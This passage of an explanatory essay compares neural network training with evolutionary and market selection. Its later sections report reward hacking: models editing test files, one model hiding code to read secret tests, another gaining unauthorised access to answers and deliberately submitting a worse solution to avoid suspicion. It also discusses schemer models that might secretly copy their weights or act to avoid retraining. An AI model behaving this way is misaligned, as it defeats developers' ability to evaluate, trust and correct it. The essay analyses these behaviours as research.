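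Methods that share this mathematical form can also produce different outcomes. The ordinary gradient and the natural gradient both fit Frank's law with the same force and differ only in the metric. In the examples above, that difference made a rare right answer take twelve times as long to spread and determined whether a second good answer kept a quarter of the probability or almost none. The law is useful for comparing methods because it shows where they differ. Predicting what a network will do still requires knowing the metric, the bias, the noise, and what the reward measures.

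*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes three ways that models in game theory and reinforcement learning can be related: they may be the same model under different names, a theorem may translate one into the other while preserving their solutions, or they may only look alike. This distinction is also useful here. A theorem connects the replicator equation to the natural gradient for separate scores. The ordinary gradient only resembles the replicator equation, although in the simplest cases it reaches the same endpoint.

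A learning rule with small steps can follow the replicator equation closely for a while and still drift away from it over a long run. Garrido-Merchán cites a 1997 result by Börgers and Sarin, in which a simple learning rule approaches the replicator equation as its steps shrink, but only over a fixed stretch of time. He gives the example of two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Under the replicator equation, their strategies circle forever around the balanced mix of one third each. When they learn by multiplicative weights in steps of 0.1, each round moves their strategies slightly outwards, and after two thousand steps a measure of their distance from the balanced mix has risen from 0.04 to 1.2.

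### Deriving optimisers from evolution

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that Frank's law is "taxonomic rather than generative". It can sort the parts of a training method under evolutionary headings but does not specify what kind of reproduction, mutation or death would produce that method. Grimmer also criticizes Frank for adding the noise term without deriving it from genetic drift.

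His own derivation starts with a large population that reproduces without sex, so that each offspring inherits its parent's parameters plus a small random mutation. Selection acts on the population as a whole in a predictable way, as the biologist Ronald Fisher described evolution. Grimmer then divides the population into small groups that wander at random, which is closer to the picture of Fisher's rival Sewall Wright. He proves that the two descriptions agree if the random wandering has a particular size. To a close approximation,

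$$W = \mu^2 I - (V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}})$$

where $W$ is the variance of the wandering, $\mu^2$ the variance that mutation adds in each direction, $I$ the identity matrix and $V$ the variance within the group that one follows. If that variance stays constant, the wandering exactly matches the mutations. If it shrinks, the wandering has to be larger, because the variation that has left the group must show up as differences between groups.

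Any division of the population that meets this condition is allowed, and each gives a different $V$. Since $V$ has the same role as Frank's metric, these choices cover many existing methods. Adding noise of the required size makes stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data at each step, a faithful simulation of evolution. The same is true of many versions of Newton's method and of natural gradient descent. Adam qualifies only after Grimmer changes its momentum term.

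This is a stronger result than a shared notation, because it describes a process of inheritance, mutation and selection that would produce the update. But it applies only to the methods with the added noise. Ordinary training gets much of its randomness from the choice of data for each batch, and that randomness is not guaranteed to have the size and shape that Grimmer's condition requires. The population is also imaginary, because the algorithm stores one set of weights and computes the gradient directly, without testing the neighbouring versions that selection would have compared. Whether such a network counts as a population depends on what varies in it and what it passes on from one step to the next.

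## What varies and what is inherited

A firm's methods carry its success from one year to the next. In a network the weights do this, since nothing else survives a training step. The competing variants are less obvious. They could be whole networks, the different answers one network gives, or the cognitive patterns inside it. Whole networks are the closest match to firms, but the usual training methods do not compare one network with another.

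### How firms pass on what they do

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter modelled an evolving industry in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Each firm in their model has a production technique, which determines how much labour and capital it needs per unit of output. The technique is a routine that the firm keeps using until losses make it search for another. Profitable firms buy more capital, while unprofitable firms shrink. Firms search by experimenting or by copying a competitor, and they copy large firms more often than small ones. They adopt a technique they find only if it would be cheaper at current wages.

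Growth and search can each improve the industry without the other. Efficient bakeries would gain market share even if no bakery changed its methods, and imitation would spread the best methods even if every bakery stayed the same size.

Neither training nor market selection looks much like biological evolution. A bakery that doubles its capital gains a second oven but has no offspring, so Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents doesn't apply. Persistence takes the place of inheritance, because the larger bakery still uses the recipe that made it grow.

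Variation among firms also differs from variation in biology. Biologists call mutation blind because a useful mutation is no more likely to occur when the organism needs it. Firms search when they are losing money, start from what they know, and test the result before adopting it. This search can improve an industry faster than blind mutation would, but profitable firms don't do it. A mediocre bakery can stay profitable if its competitors are worse, so it has no reason to look for anything better.

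Market selection lacks offspring and random mutation, at least in their usual form. Their absence from a trained network therefore does not show that training isn't selection.

### Whole networks as variants

Evolution strategies are training methods that compare whole networks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to language models with billions of weights. In each round they make 30 copies of the model and add a different set of small random numbers, $\varepsilon_n$, to the weights of each. Every copy answers the training questions, always giving its most probable answer, so differences in score come only from the weights. The program converts each copy's reward into a standardised score $Z_n$, its distance from the average in standard deviations, and moves the original weights $\theta$ towards the copies that did well:

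$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies and $\alpha$ the step size. The program then discards all 30 copies and makes new ones from the updated weights. A baker could do something similar by opening 30 stalls with slightly different recipes, closing them all after a week, and adjusting the main recipe towards those that sold best. No stall outlives its week, so nothing corresponds to a firm that grows. But variety can't run out, because every round creates the same amount.

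Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared it with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by five of their seven models.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
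| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models, although the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model and used the same evolution strategy settings for all of them. One reason may be that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that contains no success. If the smallest model solves one puzzle in a thousand, about 97 per cent of groups of 30 answers contain none. Changing the weights alters the model's answers to every puzzle at once, which may produce useful behaviour that random word choices rarely produce.

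The two kinds of method also favour different networks under the same reward, so the reward alone is not enough to predict the trained network. An evolution strategy improves the average score of many slightly altered copies of a network, so it favours weights that still work after small random changes. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small networks that found this robustness. Grimmer mentions a similar effect in biology, called "survival of the flattest", in which genomes that tolerate mutation can displace genomes with higher peak fitness when mutation rates are high. Qiu and colleagues think the preference for robust weights also explains why their method exploited flaws in the reward less than reinforcement learning did, but this is still a conjecture.

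Comparing whole networks also lets training reward a relation between two behaviours. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used an evolution strategy to train models to judge their own knowledge. The score depends on both the model's answer to a question and its separate reply about whether it knows the answer. Such a score is hard to use in ordinary training, which handles examples one at a time.

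Population-based training comes closer to Nelson and Winter's industry. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method, which trains several networks side by side by gradient descent, each with its own settings, such as the step size. Periodically, the method replaces a low-scoring network's weights and settings with those of a better one, then randomly alters the copied settings. Unlike an animal's offspring, the copy inherits everything the better network has learned, as a firm inherits a competitor's improvements when it adopts the competitor's routine.

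*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that population-based training can lead to poor performance later on because it greedily copies whatever has the best score now. Good schedules set by hand often keep the step size large for much of the training, even when a smaller one would score better in the short term. The population can get stuck like Alchian's grasshopper, which would have to climb down from its rock before it could get any higher.

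### The objection that gradient descent has no population

Ordinary training involves only one network, and gradient descent calculates each change to it directly. When the toy model learned that the capital of France is Paris, its scores for Lyon and London fell, although it had never given either answer and nobody had compared it with a version that preferred them. Critics of the market analogy conclude that training is calculation, whereas selection requires trying things out. Frank describes gradient descent as the limit of a narrowing population, but that doesn't answer their objection, because no candidates remain in the limit.

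Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, provide a better answer. They consider a single network that changes by trial and error. Each trial adds a small random number, with variance $\sigma^2$, to every weight. If the loss does not rise, the change stays. If the loss rises, the change stays with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger, and a number $\beta$ sets how strict this test is. In the limit of very small mutations, the weights $x$ then follow

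$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x) + \text{noise}$$

where $U$ is the loss and $\nabla U$ its gradient. Averaged over many runs from the same starting point, this is gradient descent with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. If the test rejects every increase in the loss, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. In simulations, the match also appeared with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

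Selection therefore doesn't need a population that exists all at once, because variants can arrive one after another and compete only with the current version. The strict test is almost the same as the search rule of Nelson and Winter's unprofitable firm, which tries a change and keeps it only if costs do not rise. On this reading, gradient descent corresponds to search inside one firm rather than competition between firms, and Alchian's doubts about trial and error apply to it more directly than his story about the travellers.

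Part of the objection still holds, because the proof concerns small mutations. A large mutation can land beyond a hill that gradient descent would have to climb. Mutation is also far less efficient than gradient descent. In a model with a billion weights, a typical mutation has a length of about 32,000σ, but the average progress downhill under the strict test is only 0.4σ per trial. Nearly all the movement is wandering, which the calculated gradient avoids. Grimmer adds that the result is no use to biologists because the acceptance rule comes from physics, not population genetics. That matters less here, because someone predicting a network from its loss only needs to know where the process leads.

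In reinforcement learning, the objection has much less force. A gradient still makes the update, but it works on the results of actual trials.

### Answers from one policy

When the variants are answers, training passes on a successful one by changing the weights to make it more probable. Developers can delete the answer's text after the training step.

Variation in training is directed, as it is in firms. A model trained on an enormous amount of text proposes answers that resemble solutions, whereas a random string of characters would almost never solve anything. But Nelson and Winter's firms search harder when they fail, while a GRPO model gets no update from a group of answers that are all wrong. It therefore doesn't change in response to the problems where new approaches are most needed.

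Reinforcement learning may produce new behaviour or only make existing behaviour more common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models, the versions before that training, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The paper gave the models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right.

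The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

A small example shows how the lines can cross. Suppose a base model solves an algebra problem in 10 per cent of attempts and a geometry problem in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the algebra problem in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the geometry problem. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

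Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 questions. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers much as a firm copies a competitor's routine, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

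Later comparisons of released models mostly agree. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting points on physics and mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. He divided the difference in scores into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the other model finished but got wrong all eight times. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5 per cent held up when he sampled again or read the solutions. Under tight length limits, most of the change came from how often the model finished, because unfinished answers score zero. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a base model given 64 attempts solved all 29 problems that had seemed solvable only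 after training, though the paper accepts that longer training can add a modest amount of real reasoning ability.

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), which used much longer training. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), *ProRL* reports that the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, and levelled off on others. Yang's comparison includes a later version of the ProRL model. At the length limit used in training, that version's entire gain in physics came from finishing its answers more often.

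Two other replies rest on fairly few attempts, and Yue's base models often needed more than that to catch up. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models and raised their success at 32 attempts. The usual order, with supervised training on worked solutions first, mainly improved success in one attempt.

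Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give stronger evidence for new behaviour. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which rules replace strings of letters with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for reaching the right final letter. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit. Through this training, the model learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step, and could solve hard problems within 16 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. A pretrained model with four billion weights showed a similar change when it learned to simplify logic circuits.

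### How rare is too rare

Both sets of results make sense if an unlikely behaviour can be built from likelier ones. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes being able to carry out each step of a solution from ever producing the complete solution. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions could do every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start improving the models.

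*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a success has to occur for RL to reinforce it. Small models play a game in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, but the key can also fail in an unchanged lock, and the two failures look the same. When the lock changes 5 per cent of the time, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. The researchers wrote all the pretraining games, so they could set how often those games showed a player switching in time.

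When the switch was common in those games, training moved the models towards the best policy. The probability of using the hammer fell from 22 to 10 per cent after one failure and rose from 56 to 77 per cent after two. Someone who knew only the reward would have predicted both changes. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, the models did not learn it in any of 90 training runs. They used the hammer less than before, because the key kept earning rewards.

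The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn to switch. One run in ten learned when this number was 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch even at a frequency of one in 232, where it had seemed unlearnable.

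Alchian distinguished the chance that somebody tries a behaviour from the chance that it survives once tried, and both can be measured in reinforcement learning. To forecast what this training will do to a model, one needs to know the reward, the base model's probabilities and the amount of training. Developers can also introduce behaviours that the model doesn't try on its own. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher write solutions to a few problems at the edge of a model's ability before each round of reinforcement learning. This raised the rate of success within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

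### How training uses up variety

As successful answers become more probable, the model tries fewer alternatives. Researchers measure the remaining variety by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer. For language models, researchers usually calculate it for each next word and take the average.

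Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, showed that the change in entropy depends on a covariance. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer interfaces, prints the formula in a form that comes to this for a single situation:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $A(a)$ is the answer's advantage, its reward compared with the average. This form applies to the natural gradient; with the ordinary gradient, $\pi(a)A(a)$ replaces $A(a)$. Entropy falls when the probable answers are also good, and rises when a rare answer does unusually well.

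The three answers with the bakeries' numbers show entropy rising and then falling. They start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the least likely answer has the highest reward. The covariance is about −0.035, and one natural gradient step raises the entropy from 1.03 to 1.06. After ten steps, the answer with the highest reward has become the most likely, and the entropy has fallen to 0.84.

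In real training the covariance was positive most of the time, so entropy kept falling. Cui and colleagues trained eleven models and found that in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance $R$ and entropy followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

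The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. At zero entropy, performance cannot exceed $b - a$, and the researchers could estimate this ceiling early in training. The Price equation also implies a ceiling, since selection cannot improve an average once the variants no longer differ.

Cui and colleagues then restrained the updates for the few words with the highest covariance. The better of their two techniques raised the average score across seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2 for a model with 32 billion weights, and from 38.6 to 40.6 for one with 7 billion.

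The curve does not hold for training in general, however. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a reward for variety whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Performance on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than without the addition, so the model's gains did not require a loss of entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the 7-billion-weight model still solved 71 per cent of a standard set of problems. In the same study, accuracy under one of Cui's own remedies fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps and did not recover, because nearly all the model's answers failed.

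Total entropy is probably too crude a measure of useful variety, because it counts two wordings of the same mistake as well as two different ideas. Similarly, if a town's twenty bakeries differ only in the colour of their signs, that variety wouldn't help the town survive a rise in the price of flour.

### Patterns inside one network

A network's answer is discarded after grading, but the computation that produced it can be used again on other questions. In this respect, cognitive patterns resemble a firm's routines more than answers do. A bakery's routines spread because they help make the bread that customers buy.

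The chest experiment gives evidence that such patterns can be what spreads. It had nine rules, each linking a different obstacle to its usual tool. Across the 210 training runs in which the switch was rare, the model learned to switch on none of the rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some but not all in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that training had reinforced a general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. A prediction based on how often the model had tried each tool on each obstacle would have been wrong.

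Rewards for whole answers can also spread patterns that contributed nothing to success. Alchian's businessmen faced this problem when they copied whatever successful firms had in common. Abdulsalam and colleagues studied it by comparing GRPO with a method that trains the model to imitate its own successful answers. Imitation improved the model faster at first, but it taught many invalid steps that happened to occur in those answers. GRPO makes a step more probable only if it is more common among the right answers to a question than among the wrong ones. GRPO does this by subtracting the group's average reward, which only reduces noise, so the benefit presumably comes from the noise reduction.

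Patterns also fit the idea of selection less neatly because they have no separate measure of success, whereas a firm has its own accounts and an answer has its own reward. Several patterns can use the same weights, one may matter only when another is present, and they may compete for influence. Abdulsalam and colleagues could identify the shortcuts in their study only because they knew every rule of the artificial language and could label each step the model wrote.

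How much a network can store also affects which patterns training produces. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts a network's weights with the human genome. Natural selection shapes a brain through about 750 megabytes of DNA, so it has to use short instructions with wide effects. On this account, genes that make people truly friendly are a simple way to make people who look friendly. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and can instead store a vast number of separate responses. A model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the size of the genome.

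A firm is closer to the genome in how little information it can pass on. A chain that opens its hundredth bakery has to teach its methods through a manual and a few weeks of training, which favours rules that work in many situations.

A network's capacity doesn't determine what it learns. The essay accepts that gradient descent has some preference for simple solutions, and the models that learned all nine rules together clearly acquired something general. But those rules had the same structure, so a single habit was enough to earn the reward on all of them. A large model trains on questions that have much less in common, and it has the capacity to learn many of them separately.

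## What selection rewards, and what can be inferred about the survivor's aims

A firm's routines and a network's cognitive patterns spread when their results score well. The score is separate from the quality it stands for, and both are separate from whatever the firm or network is trying to achieve. For a bakery, the score is the profit it needs to survive, the quality is good bread baked without waste, and the aim may be to get rich or to preserve a grandfather's recipe. For a model that writes programs, the score is the number of tests the programs pass, the quality is whether they work, and the aim is whatever the model pursues in writing them, if anything.

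Alchian's argument about market selection relies only on firms' results. He wrote that plants grow on the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. Someone who looks only at the survivors may think they adapted to their environment, when the environment "adopted" them. Survival is direct evidence about a firm's results, but much weaker evidence about its efficiency or its owner's motives.

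### Profit and efficiency

Economists studying whether markets favour efficient producers long had to measure productivity using revenue, because most data on individual producers leave out prices. They compared the value of a producer's sales with the inputs it used, which can make a less efficient producer look more productive. Suppose two bakeries employ ten people each. One bakes 1,000 loaves a day and sells them for £2 each, and the other bakes 800 and sells them for £3 each in a fashionable street. The first makes more loaves per worker, 100 against 80, but the second takes in more money per worker, £240 against £200.

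In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. Producers with high physical productivity, meaning output per unit of input, tended to charge low prices, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge high prices. Efficiency and demand had separate and opposing effects on survival, and earlier studies had understated both effects by combining them in one revenue figure. They also found that young producers charged less than established ones, so revenue figures made newcomers look less productive than they were.

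A business that displaces another may therefore be more profitable without being more efficient. For example, a bakery on a fashionable street may outlast a more efficient one because of its location. The working-paper version raises this possibility about much of the earlier evidence. It does not undermine Alchian's forecast, since he had profit in mind from the start, but it does weaken the inference that a surviving firm must be good at making things.

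### Scores that rise without the work

In training, the corresponding problem is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its developers did not intend. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research trained two open models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and several others. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

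*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* shows the same thing under controlled conditions. It placed language models in four games, each with a loophole, such as a measure that only roughly tracked the real goal or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

Reward hacking spreads like any other rewarded behaviour. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at a hard programming problem 98 per cent of the time, and one honest attempt in ten passes. The other 2 per cent of the time it edits the tests and always passes. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.118. Honest attempts earn 0.1 on average, slightly less than that, while editing the tests earns 1. A policy gradient method will therefore make editing the tests more common, just as it did with the right answer to 17 × 6.

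We would again predict this model's behaviour better from what passes the tests than from the developers' wish for working programs. But predicting that a model will get the highest available score can also be wrong. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

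These cases show that a model can score well without having the quality the score is meant to measure. They don't show what the model is aiming for, because it can edit test files out of a narrow habit, with no general interest in its score.

### Turner's objection and the replies

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to assume that networks trained with policy gradient methods come to aim at reward. In the multiplication example, the reward of 1 for answering 102 was not part of the question or the answer. The training algorithm used it afterwards to set the size and direction of the change to the weights. The model could have learned the right answer without having any concept of reward.

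In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts away rubbish. Each press strengthens whatever computation led the robot to act, perhaps one that recognises rubbish and starts a grabbing movement. A computation about the button could be strengthened only if it had already helped to choose the action.

Turner also denied that selection on reward gives any special advantage to networks that want reward. If the trainer presses the reward button exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, a robot that aims at full bins gets as much reward as one that aims at button presses. If good bread is also profitable, a baker who loves bread is as likely to stay in business as one who loves money. Human evolution is a well-known counterexample to the idea that selecting for something produces a creature that wants it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people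 now use contraception to limit how many children they have.

One reply is that the argument covers too few systems. A chess program such as AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the resulting positions. The deeper it searches, the more its choices depend on the actual result of the game, even if its network has learned to overvalue captured pieces. In that sense the program does aim at its score. A network trained by policy gradients might also learn to plan internally, so the argument could fail even if it were restricted to those methods. Turner answered that training a network on past scores does not by itself make the whole system pursue the score for its own sake.

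A better reply is that Turner's robot begins with no concept of reward, whereas a language model has already been pretrained on text about graders and reinforcement learning. Its first attempts can therefore include thoughts about what a grader will reward, and training can reinforce those thoughts from the start. Turner later accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doubts that it will arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

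Turner doesn't accept that reward hacking refutes his argument. A model that edits its tests has found an unintended way to pass them, which is different from preferring a higher reward to a finished task. This distinction seems right, and the replies don't overturn his main point that selection on reward alone doesn't imply that the resulting network wants reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network does.

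### Motives that fit the reward equally well

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to identify which motives selection allows. They treat a model's decisions as the joint result of many cognitive patterns. A pattern's influence is how much the probabilities of the model's actions would change if the pattern were removed. For example, if removing a pattern reduced the model's chance of editing the tests from 30 to 2 per cent, the pattern had a lot of influence on that action.

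Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it expects to lead to some result X. The definition is deliberately loose, so X could be a large fortune or a closing bracket after every opening bracket. They say they are describing inputs and outputs, and don't claim that anything inside the network looks like a motive or a belief. This is therefore also an as-if prediction, but it applies to parts of a network instead of the whole.

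Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the work. They draw the causes and effects as a graph, which in simplified form looks like this:

$$\text{actions} \rightarrow \text{tests passed and judge's score} \rightarrow \text{reward} \rightarrow \text{influence in use} \rightarrow \text{later effects}$$

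"Influence in use" is the influence a pattern still has when people use the finished model. To estimate how strongly training selects a pattern, one works out which actions the pattern would lead the model to take, then follows the arrows on the graph to see how much those actions add to the pattern's influence. For a motivation to bring about X, one can often just find X on the graph and ask whether a model that is good at bringing about X would increase its own influence in the process.

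Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is faulty and fails correct programs. A model that aims to write correct code passes nine, while a model that aims to pass tests passes all ten, so training slightly favours the second model. If the reward has any flaw that a model can find, the motive the developers intended is not the one that training rewards most.

A stranger example is a model that wants a high number in the log file where the program records its rewards. The file has no effect on training. If the model can only get a high number by passing the tests, it earns as much reward as any other. If it can edit the file directly, it will do that instead and gain no influence. How well this motive does therefore depends on what the model can do.

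In the simplified graph, three kinds of motive earn the highest reward. Fitness-seekers want influence itself or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want some later effect that they can achieve only by keeping their influence, so they earn reward as a means to it. The standard example is a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. Mallen and Shlegeris call the third kind kludges, which are combinations of narrower motives that together produce the most highly rewarded behaviour. A kludge might combine a motive to pass any tests with a motive to please the judge when there is one.

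Three bakers could each bake 100 loaves a day for different reasons. One watches the accounts, one wants money to buy a football club, and one follows inherited rules that happen to suit the town. Their books would look identical. Models with different aims can likewise behave the same way until the action that earns the most reward would reduce their influence. For example, developers might offer a high reward for a harmful act to see whether a model accepts. A model that aims for reward accepts, while one that aims for influence refuses, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it.

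The three kinds are only roughly equal, and Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons why each might do worse than the graph suggests. A schemer may give up some influence to pursue its real goal, perhaps by secretly copying its weights elsewhere, or it may mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught. A collection of narrow motives has trouble with a new kind of training task when it has no suitable habit. A general motive can already lead to the rewarded action on such a task, so training strengthens it. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and then one narrow motive for each would be enough.

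The loose definition of a motivation fits any behaviour, because one can always describe a model as wanting to do exactly what it does in each situation. Mallen and Shlegeris regard this as an advantage, since it lets them treat goals and habits in the same way. But it also means that the definition predicts nothing by itself, like the Price equation, which holds for any change in a population. Mallen and Shlegeris's predictions come from the graph and from assumptions about which motives are likely in the first place.

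Training might also change a model's beliefs without changing its motives. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a model that wants to do what its developers want, but loses reward because it did not hard-code the expected answer to a faulty test. It may come to want to pass tests by any means, or it may conclude that the developers like hard-coded answers. It would write the same programs in training either way. If the developers later explained convincingly that they dislike hard-coding, only the model with the mistaken belief would stop.

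### Selection and the starting odds

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, which starts with prior probabilities and updates them on evidence. Selection by reward corresponds to the update, and the "implicit prior" covers everything else that makes a motive more or less likely, including what a network learned in pretraining.

These two factors resemble Alchian's, in that selection by reward corresponds to the chance that a behaviour survives once tried, and the implicit prior resembles the chance that somebody tries it. Mallen and Shlegeris make the same use of the prior when they suggest that many current models do not hack rewards in certain ways because they never tried to during training. But the implicit prior also has to separate motives that lead to the same behaviour. Alchian could ignore such differences because the same loaves sell for the same price whatever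 the baker's motives.

The considerations that make up the prior favour different motives. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motive could take up fewer weights than a long list of narrow ones. Schemers may also be likely because so many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. Speed counts against schemers, since a habit works without reasoning about the distant future. A schemer that does nothing but earn reward throughout training might also lose its original long-term goal and keep only the pursuit of reward. The intended motive may be more likely if developers have described it to the model clearly and often. Nobody knows how much each consideration should count, so the prior is the least reliable part of the selection model.

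Suppose a model starts with 80 per cent of its weight on the intended motive, 15 per cent on a collection of narrow motives and 5 per cent on reward-seeking. Each round of selection multiplies the intended motive's weight by 0.6 and the other two weights by 0.9, then rescales all three to add up to 100 per cent.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended motive | 80% | 73% | 6% |
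| Narrow motives | 15% | 20% | 70% |
| Reward-seeking | 5% | 7% | 23% |

The least fit motive is still by far the most common after one round, but it has almost disappeared after ten. The narrow motives are still three times as common as reward-seeking, as they were at the start, and more selection of this kind would never change that ratio. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) similarly concludes that the strategies a model first explores can determine which solution it learns, and that a reward function does not fully specify the underlying cognition.

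Alchian thought that the chance a behaviour would survive was related to the chance it would be tried, but he doubted that firms have an "inner directed urge toward perfection" that would make the two closely related. A model that works out what the grader will reward, and acts on it, has something like that urge. It tries a behaviour because the behaviour would earn reward, even on a task it has never seen. The assumption that such a model maximises reward would be close to a literal description, and would predict its behaviour in many more situations than it would for a model with a set of habits.

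### Breeders and natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training a network for a target doesn't ensure that the network will care about the target. They compare this to natural selection, which favored reproductive success for a very long time yet produced people who often care about other things and use contraception.

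Critics reply that training is more like selective breeding. A dog breeder decides which traits count, controls the conditions in which the animals live, and can change the criterion after looking at a litter. Developers have the same choices when they assemble data and write a reward function. By contrast, nobody chose reproductive success as the criterion of natural selection, or profit as the criterion of the market, where it results from countless separate decisions to buy and sell. Breeding turned wolves into animals that mostly get on well with people, which is a more encouraging precedent for training than humans using contraception despite having been selected for reproductive success.

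Developers can choose the selection criterion, which helps most when a score fails to track the quality it stands for. A developer who discovers that a model edits its tests can lock the test files and train again, whereas no one can redefine profit whenever it rewards the wrong firm. Choosing the criterion helps less with the gap between the score and the model's aim, because selection acts only on visible behavior. A breeder who keeps only the puppies that stay calm around visitors will get calm dogs, but some of them may be fond of visitors and others too frightened to move.

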